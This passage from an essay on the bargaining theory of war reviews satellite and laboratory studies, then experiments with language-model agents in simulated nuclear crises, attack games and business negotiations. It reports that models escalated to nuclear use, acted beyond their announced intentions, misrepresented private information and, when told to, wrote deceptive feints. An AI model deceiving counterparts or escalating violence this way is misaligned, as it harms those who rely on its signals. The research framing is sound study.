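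Lake kept the bargaining approach, and by 2025 he was treating it as the accepted one. Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025) describes a change from the intuitive idea that states fight for victory to an understanding of war as a failure of bargaining.

### Spy satellites and serious disputes

All of these cases are wars, so they leave out disputes in which the same conditions existed and nobody fought. Statistical studies include those disputes. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that militarised disputes with many casualties were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites. The effect was especially strong when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke say that satellite owners were less likely to be attacked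 even after they allowed for military power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

A significant result is one that chance alone would seldom produce, but it doesn't show that satellites caused the difference, because countries do not acquire them at random. In the 1960s the only pair with satellites on both sides was the United States and the Soviet Union, which had an overwhelming reason to avoid war whatever they could see from orbit. Statistical controls can account only for the differences between countries that researchers measure. The statistical result is consistent with a historical study, *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023), which argues that satellites gave both superpowers unprecedented amounts of information and ended the shortage of intelligence that marked the early Cold War.

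Early and Gartzke explain why researchers have struggled to find a systematic link between technology and war. If a new weapon gives one side an advantage, the other side usually knows it and concedes more. The weapon then changes the terms of the peace, as in the bargaining model, and the number of wars may stay the same. They chose to study satellites partly because they expected the effect to be easier to observe.

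Satellites also differ from most spying because they work even when everyone knows about them. A government that has secretly discovered a flaw in its rival's defences can't use the discovery in negotiations, because the rival would repair the flaw, so it is tempted to use the secret in an attack. What a satellite sees is much harder to hide, so its owner loses little by revealing that it is watching. A potential attacker then knows that it has lost the advantage of surprise, and the potential victim has less reason to strike first out of fear.

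Satellites provide better intelligence, but they also weaken the advantage of striking first, and the satellite data cannot separate the two effects. In the first-strike dispute, reducing the first striker's chance of winning from 0.75 to 0.65 was enough to make peace stable, even though neither side learned anything new about the other's strength.

The distinction matters for states that use AI to gather intelligence. Early and Gartzke put hacking in the same category as traditional spying, because hackers lose their access once the target discovers the intrusion and closes the gap. An AI system that excelled at breaking into a rival's networks would thus supply the kind of knowledge most useful in a surprise attack. Evidence that satellites promote peace is a poor reason to expect the same from such a system, though it would be more relevant to AI systems that analyse satellite images.

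Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, as its troops gathered on the border, Gartzke and Early wrote in Good Authority, a political science publication, that Russia had lost any chance of strategic surprise. They suggested that succeeding without surprise would take an invasion so large that it "could give Putin pause". They also warned that satellites can show what a government is doing but not why. Russia invaded anyway, after a build-up in public view. One war does not refute a finding about the average of many disputes, but it does show that a state can lose the advantage of surprise and still choose to fight. After the invasion, Gartzke and Early continued to argue that satellites make aggression less useful, now because they help Ukrainian soldiers see where Russia is preparing to strike.

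*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) identifies a further limit of statistical work on war. If uncertainty is necessary for war, the conditions that are supposed to cause war must also be present among states that don't fight. Otherwise governments could recognize the dangerous situations and settle. Researchers can find conditions that make war more likely, but what finally separates the disputes that end in war from the rest will look like chance and fall into the error term, the part of the data that a statistical model leaves unexplained. For the same reason, a pattern in past wars may not hold for actors who are good enough at inference to notice it, because they would take it into account when they bargain.

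### Preventive war in the laboratory

An experimenter can assign conditions at random, which removes the selection problem. Experiments are especially useful for studying preventive war, because the theory depends on how much leaders care about the future, which researchers have found almost impossible to measure in historical cases. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) turned Fearon's model of preventive war into a game that students played for money.

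Two anonymous players divided a prize worth $1 in each period. Player A offered player B a share, and B could accept or reject it. A rejection stood for war. It cost each player 20 cents and started a lottery, and the winner took the whole prize in that period and every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 from then on, and both players knew this. After each period, a computer decided at random whether the game would continue, with a probability of 0.7 in one version and 0.3 in the other. Tingley recruited 72 students, 36 for each version.

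In the version with the longer future, war in the first period is worth 0.7 ÷ 0.3 − 0.2, or about $2.13, to B. B can expect at most about $1.56 from peace, even if A gives it the whole first prize, because A will take most of the later ones. B should therefore reject every offer. In the version with the shorter future, war is worth only $0.80 to B, and B should accept any first offer of at least 73 cents.

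The students played the game many times, each time against a new opponent, and then repeated the whole series. The table shows how often B rejected A's first offer.

| First offers | Chance of continuing 0.7 | Chance of continuing 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first series | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second series | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, first series | 43% | 24% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, second series | 61% | 35% |

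The first time the students played, the length of the future made no difference overall. Once they had experience, those with the longer future fought more often, 63 percent of the time versus 51 percent. That difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.08), but when offers were generous the rates were 61 percent and 35 percent, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Tingley found the effect that Fearon's model implies, and it grew as the students came to understand the game.

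In theory, nobody with a long future should accept the first offer, but about two in five players still did so even when they had experience. With the shorter future, players fought more than the theory predicts, partly because A offered too little. An offer of 73 cents would have been enough, but the average was 56 cents in the first series and 63 cents in the second. A few of the rejections were also correct in theory, because an offer of 70 cents falls just short. Experience did not make these players more likely to accept a good offer; their rejection rate rose from 24 to 35 percent.

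Tingley then had students in a game theory course play the version with the longer future, some before a lecture on repeated games and some after it. The lecture covered the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a longer future can support cooperation, but the students who had heard it did not simply try to cooperate more. They made higher offers and were also about 9 percentage points more likely to reject one. The margin of error for rejections runs from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely, so the lecture may have had no effect on them.

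This is the most direct evidence that a better understanding of a dispute can lead to more fighting. Only some extra practice and one lecture moved people towards the theory's prediction, which in this game was war. Tingley expects experienced leaders to reach that point sooner than students. He also sees no clear reason why leaders would be less affected by a longer future, though he acknowledges that nobody had yet established whether results from students apply to them.

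The students in Tingley's experiment knew exactly when power would shift and by how much, but real leaders don't. Bismarck, the German chancellor, said that no government that considered a war inevitable would leave the enemy to choose the moment. He later became more cautious, comparing preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". A leader who isn't sure that a rival will become dangerous has a reason to wait, and better forecasting would remove that reason when the danger is real.

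Other laboratory work supports the importance of commitment. An experiment by McBride and Skaperdas, which used a different model, also found that a longer future led to more waste. Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) compared the two main causes and found that the commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict, while private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. Private information can add little conflict when players already have a strong reason to fight, but it may well be the main danger in disputes where power is stable.

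None of these students risked their lives, and Tingley's players had no way to talk, prove anything or sign an agreement. He proposed testing whether talk alone could solve the commitment problem or whether the players would need something costlier. He also cited theoretical work by Chadefaux, who showed that the problem can disappear if two sides can bargain over the distribution of power itself, so that the rising side can give up some future strength in exchange for peace.

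## Experiments with AI agents in crises and negotiations

Language models can play games like Tingley's thousands of times, so researchers can compare weaker players with stronger ones. Such an experiment can bear on the causes of war only if its rules include one of those causes and a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting.

Early experiments were simpler. In 2017 Lewis and colleagues trained small neural networks to negotiate over how to divide a few objects, and some learned to feign interest in a worthless item so they could concede it later. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China,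 and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded. Payne objects that such studies usually ask for a single decision or use simple payoffs, so reputations have no time to form.

### Crises with nothing to divide

Payne's own experiment had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about.

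In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each a score that the models couldn't see: −95 for surrender, 0 for returning to the starting positions, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1000 for all-out nuclear war. In general, the side with the higher score gained territory in proportion to the gap. A side with a five-point lead won outright. Otherwise, the side ahead at the end won.

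Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached strategic nuclear threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and a random accident that Payne built into the game escalated it to all-out war.

No model chose any of the eight actions that scored below zero, which included symbolic gestures, small withdrawals and a proposed ceasefire. The closest the models came to a concession was returning to the starting positions, which they did 45 times (6.9 percent of the time). When one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other reduced its level of violence in the next turn only 25 percent of the time.

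The rules of Payne's game explain much of this. Territory decided the winner, and one side's gain was the other's loss. In the 100-point dispute, by contrast, settlements from 30 to 70 exist because war destroys 40 points. If war destroyed nothing, the only settlement left would be an even split, which neither side would prefer to fighting. Fighting in Payne's game wore down both armies, but these losses did not count directly towards the result. A side that proposed a ceasefire while its rival kept attacking lost ground, and no action let a side trade territory for something else. The models could therefore act peacefully, but no bargain would have helped both sides to win.

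The models might still have cared about the destruction, since Payne notes that the code does not specify the leaders' goals. GPT-5.2 seems to have given it some weight when there was no deadline. In those games, the median score of its highest action was 175, which corresponds to moving nuclear weapons forward without using them, and it lost all four games against other models. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for 40 turns without going beyond an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. With a deadline, the median rose to 900, and GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games. Payne suspects that its restraint came from training in which human raters rewarded harmless answers, though he says nobody outside the company can prove this.

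Several scenarios also included causes of war from the bargaining model, but mostly by describing them. In one, the two sides competed for an indivisible stake, a mining concession that would go entirely to whoever held more territory at the deadline. In another, each side read that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation.

Two scenarios described a rising power challenging a declining one, but under the published rules only fighting changed military strength, so neither side grew stronger by waiting. The briefing also urged the rising side to act now, whereas in Fearon's model the declining side has a reason to hurry. Payne found reasoning about closing windows of opportunity in every one of these games. Some of it came from the briefing. Claude, playing the rising power, wrote that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not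 come again". These games are therefore weak evidence about how models would respond to a real shift in power.

### Promises with nothing behind them

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler game, which does have a peaceful outcome that is better for both sides than war. In each period, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The prompt ranks the outcomes without giving numbers. Attacking a peaceful rival is best, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The first-strike dispute has the same ranking, with payoffs of 55, 50, 30 and 5, so Chupilkin's game contains a commitment problem. It has no private information about strength and no way to divide the stakes differently.

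The players were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In the basic version, the agents did not know how many periods there would be, though the code stopped every game after ten. Chupilkin then changed one condition at a time by adding a third agent, telling the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting them send public messages. Each model played each version 20 times, always against copies of itself, for 320 games in all. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war. The figures for individual models are calculated from the overall rates and differences that Chupilkin reports.

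| Model | Basic version | Three agents | Known end | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All models | 65 | 81 | 100 | 42.5 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini come from the same company, so comparing them is the best test here of whether a more capable model keeps the peace more often. In the basic version, GPT-5 had 19 wars and GPT-5 Mini had 15, a difference that could be chance, but with public messages GPT-5 had 18 and GPT-5 Mini had 6. Sonnet never attacked in the basic version, although it faced the same ranking of outcomes as GPT-5, which shows that a model's disposition can matter more than its ability.

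In their private explanations, GPT-5 agents often argued from the worst case, as in "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Sonnet described restraint as a way to test whether the other side would cooperate, and valued the many peaceful periods that might follow. Adding a third agent made the worst case more likely. If each rival has a 30 percent chance of attacking, an agent's risk of being attacked is 30 percent with one rival and 51 percent with two. In 33 of the 65 wars among three agents, all three attacked at once.

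Knowing when the game would end led the models to war in all 80 games, even between copies of Sonnet, and in 60 of them war began in the first period. Several models explained their choice by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last period to the first. In the tenth and last period, both sides attack because there is no future to protect. Since each expects this whatever happens in the ninth period, there seems to be no reason to wait in the ninth either, and so on back to the start.

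The argument for attacking at the start depends on whether the agents collect payoffs in every period or only at the end, which the prompt does not specify. If only the final outcome counts, the argument is correct. But suppose the agents collect the payoffs of the first-strike dispute in every period until an attack ends the payments. An agent that waits in the ninth period then gets 50, plus 30 from the mutual attack in the tenth, while one that attacks in the ninth gets 55 and nothing afterwards. Two agents that expect each other to wait should therefore keep the peace for nine periods. The models that attacked at once may have applied a familiar argument to a game it did not necessarily fit, and better inference alone could not have told them which reading was right.

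Public messages cut the rate of war from 65 to 42.5 percent. The messages were cheap talk, and the other agent could see them only in later periods. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first period, before any agent had read its rival's messages. War broke out in that period in 51 of the 80 basic games, compared with 33 of the 80 games with messages. Perhaps the prospect of talking made restraint seem more promising, or the mention of public messages in the prompt made the models more cooperative. Once a game got past the first period, peace almost always lasted, breaking down in one of 29 basic games and one of 47 games with messages.

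The messages varied widely between models. GPT-5 argued openly for attacking in nearly half of its messages. It sometimes proposed a rule that any agent planning to attack should announce it one period ahead, but nothing enforced this rule, and an agent would have gained most by breaking it. Sonnet wrote about partnership and mutual trust, and Gemini about shared long-term gains.

Program equilibrium, in which each side's program can read the other's before acting, could make such a promise more credible. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested two abilities that this requires, the first of which is predicting what a program will do. The researchers gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right about 88 percent of the time. Reasoning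 step by step before answering greatly improved the accuracy of some smaller models, raising Mistral Small's from 40 to 80 percent. The models had more trouble predicting programs that made random choices.

The other ability is writing programs that do well against rivals who can read them. In this part, agents running on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, wrote programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game. Each match had ten stages, and the researchers ran each pairing ten times. Before writing a new program, an agent could study its opponent's previous one, and the programs could also read each other during play. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit their opponents, and only their programs contained feints, but they did not score substantially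 more than their opponents.

The matches modestly support the idea that open code limits exploitation. All the agents ran on the same model, so the matches cannot show whether stronger models would cooperate more often. The paper also cites earlier work in which agents trained by trial and error did not settle on cooperation even though they could see each other's strategies.

AI systems can also act as the inspector. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) determines how eight simple programs behave in every pairing when each can read the other's code. People wrote some of the proofs by hand, and an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude models produced others, which the proof-checking software Lean then verified. A government relying on such a proof would have to trust the checker and the claim that the rival was really running the program, but not the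 AI that wrote the proof. Shared code shows what a side will do but not how strong it is, so these experiments do not test verifiable disclosure of private information.

### Haggling over hidden information

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied private information in 9,840 business negotiations between AI agents. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. They take turns making offers, with written messages attached, for up to ten rounds, and neither earns anything without a deal.

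The main experiment varied demand (high or low), who made the first offer (buyer or seller) and the two sides' patience (four combinations). The researchers set patience with a discount factor of 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9 per round, which both sides knew. Nine models each played all 16 combinations 15 times against a copy of themselves, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. The models were a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older or weaker baseline from each of three companies, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

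Liang and Xu could compare the results with a known solution, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs consistently with what the other side does. The table shows the profit from each deal as a share of the most the two firms could have earned together, before and after subtracting the cost of delay.

| Tier | Reached agreement | Average rounds | Share of possible profit | Share after delay | Deals with a loss for one side |
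|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | None |

More capable models settled slightly more often, found better contracts and almost never accepted a deal that lost them money, which every model had been told to refuse. But the flagships took half a round longer on average to settle than the baselines, and did no better than them when delay was penalized. If each round of refusal meant another month of fighting, the flagships would have fought slightly longer wars. In a separate test, giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason shortened its negotiations without changing how often it reached a deal.

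Some of the delay came from poor use of information, and better inference would have helped the models agree sooner. In equilibrium, a seller who moves first makes an offer designed for a high-demand buyer, who accepts it. A low-demand buyer refuses, which reveals its type, and the two sides agree in the next round. The AI sellers instead opened with an average of 60.5 units, almost halfway between the two levels of demand. This offer fits neither type of buyer well, and a refusal gives the seller less evidence of which type it is facing.

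High-demand buyers also had a familiar reason to misrepresent their demand. If the seller can leave the buyer only 13 percent of the joint profit, an honest high-demand buyer earns about 281. It would earn about 364 by posing as a low-demand buyer and accepting that buyer's contract for 40 units, because it can sell all 40. If the two sides split the profit equally, an honest buyer earns 1,080 and one that pretends earns only 720. A high-demand buyer therefore gains by pretending when its bargaining position is weak, for example because it is impatient.

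An analysis of the agents' reasoning found that high-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones in 13.8 percent of cases on average, while low-demand buyers tried to pass as another type in only 1.3 percent. The models identified the incentive to misrepresent but did not respond to it as the theory predicts. Impatient buyers, who had the most to gain from imitation, imitated least.

The high agreement rate doesn't show that the models could avoid a war over private information. The buyer's private information was how much a deal was worth to it, and both sides got nothing if they walked away, whatever that value was. In the earlier example where B could be strong or weak, a strong B rejected A's low offer because it expected 55 from war, but no buyer here had a comparable alternative. The negotiators could also revise a rejected offer up to ten times. There was no commitment problem either, because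 the rules treated any agreement as final.

Greater capability had a clearer effect on who got the better deal. GPT-5-mini kept 35.2 percent of the profit when it bought from the stronger GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 kept 52.3 percent when it bought from GPT-5-mini. The two models reached agreement every time, so the stronger one gained by getting better terms. This pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's flagship kept only 27.3 percent when it sold to the flagships of the other two companies.

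Payne's simulated crises also gave the models reasons to hide their intentions, and the model that best predicted its opponents was no more peaceful than the others. Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's next action by 85 points on average, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. The games offered no shared gain from peace, and Claude's forecasts helped it win eight of its twelve games against other models. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of all its games, more than either GPT-5.2 or Gemini.

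Claude also used its reputation for doing what it announced. At low levels of violence its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but in the middle range, around the first use of nuclear weapons, it did more than it had announced in 70 percent of cases. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time at any level, so opponents found it hard to believe. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, and its rivals learned that it would hold back, which gave them a reason to attack in a game with a winner and a loser.

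Those forecasts failed when GPT-5.2 faced a deadline. In one game, Claude led by almost four points with one turn left. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness and expected at most a demonstration explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real strike, but still forecast something milder. Better reasoning from the information the models already had would have given more weight to how the deadline changed GPT-5.2's incentives.

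Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility can speed up escalation. He cites the game between two copies of Claude, which trusted each other's signals and finished in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 trusted each other just as much and played for 40 turns with no nuclear strike, while two copies of Gemini trusted each other less and finished in nine. Each pair played one game, and the models' differing willingness to escalate explains the results at least as well as mutual credibility does.

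### What simulated crises cannot show

Nobody dies in a simulated war, and losing one has no consequences for the model. Payne suggests that the models used nuclear weapons so readily partly because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Another possibility is that they treated the crisis as a game and played to win. The two explanations have very different implications for a real crisis, and the games cannot show which is right. Simulated business deals are more realistic. Liang and Xu note that Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate small supply contracts, and an agent's job there is much the same as in the experiment.

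The results also depend heavily on the prompt. Payne's deadlines came with scenarios that were alarming in other ways, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. One briefing said that the model's country faced destruction and that "all options must be considered". In the supply-chain experiment, the patience figures in the prompt accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the profit. Chupilkin did not vary the wording of his prompts. He argues that there is no well-defined set of all possible prompts to sample from, and instead checks that his results hold when he leaves out any one model. This suggests that no single model drives his results, but a different wording might still have changed Sonnet's result from no wars to many.

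It is also hard to test a theory on models that were trained on text about it. The training data included Schelling's work and countless explanations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so when Gemini wrote that it would use backward induction, it may have been repeating a textbook. Payne answers that the three models behaved very differently with identical briefings, so they were not simply re-enacting the Cold War. The differences show that the briefing did not fully determine the models' behavior, but each model could still have drawn on a different part of the same literature.

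*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* includes a partial check for memorisation. The researchers removed the comments from each program and replaced every name with meaningless text, so a model could not recognise a famous strategy by its label. The accuracy of o4-mini fell only from 87.6 to 84.2 percent, which suggests it was mostly following the logic of the code. The researchers also chose the coin game partly because models have seen far less written about it. Crisis simulations could be tested in the same way, by changing the setting and vocabulary while keeping the incentives fixed.

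Similar caution applies to the models' written reasoning because, as Chupilkin points out, it is text produced under instructions and may not show what caused a choice. His breakdown also counts each period separately, so a peaceful game contributes up to ten entries per agent, while a war in the first period contributes one. In the basic version, half of all entries were about the value of cooperation, although most games ended in war.

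Payne says that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings and that newer versions would soon replace the models he tested. Models from different companies differ in training as well as capability, so pairs from the same company, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, are more informative about the effect of capability.

A closer test of preventive war would have AI agents play Tingley's game with and without a way to make promises binding, using several models from the same company. Chupilkin proposes a similar extension of his framework, adding private information about strength and institutions that can verify or enforce commitments.
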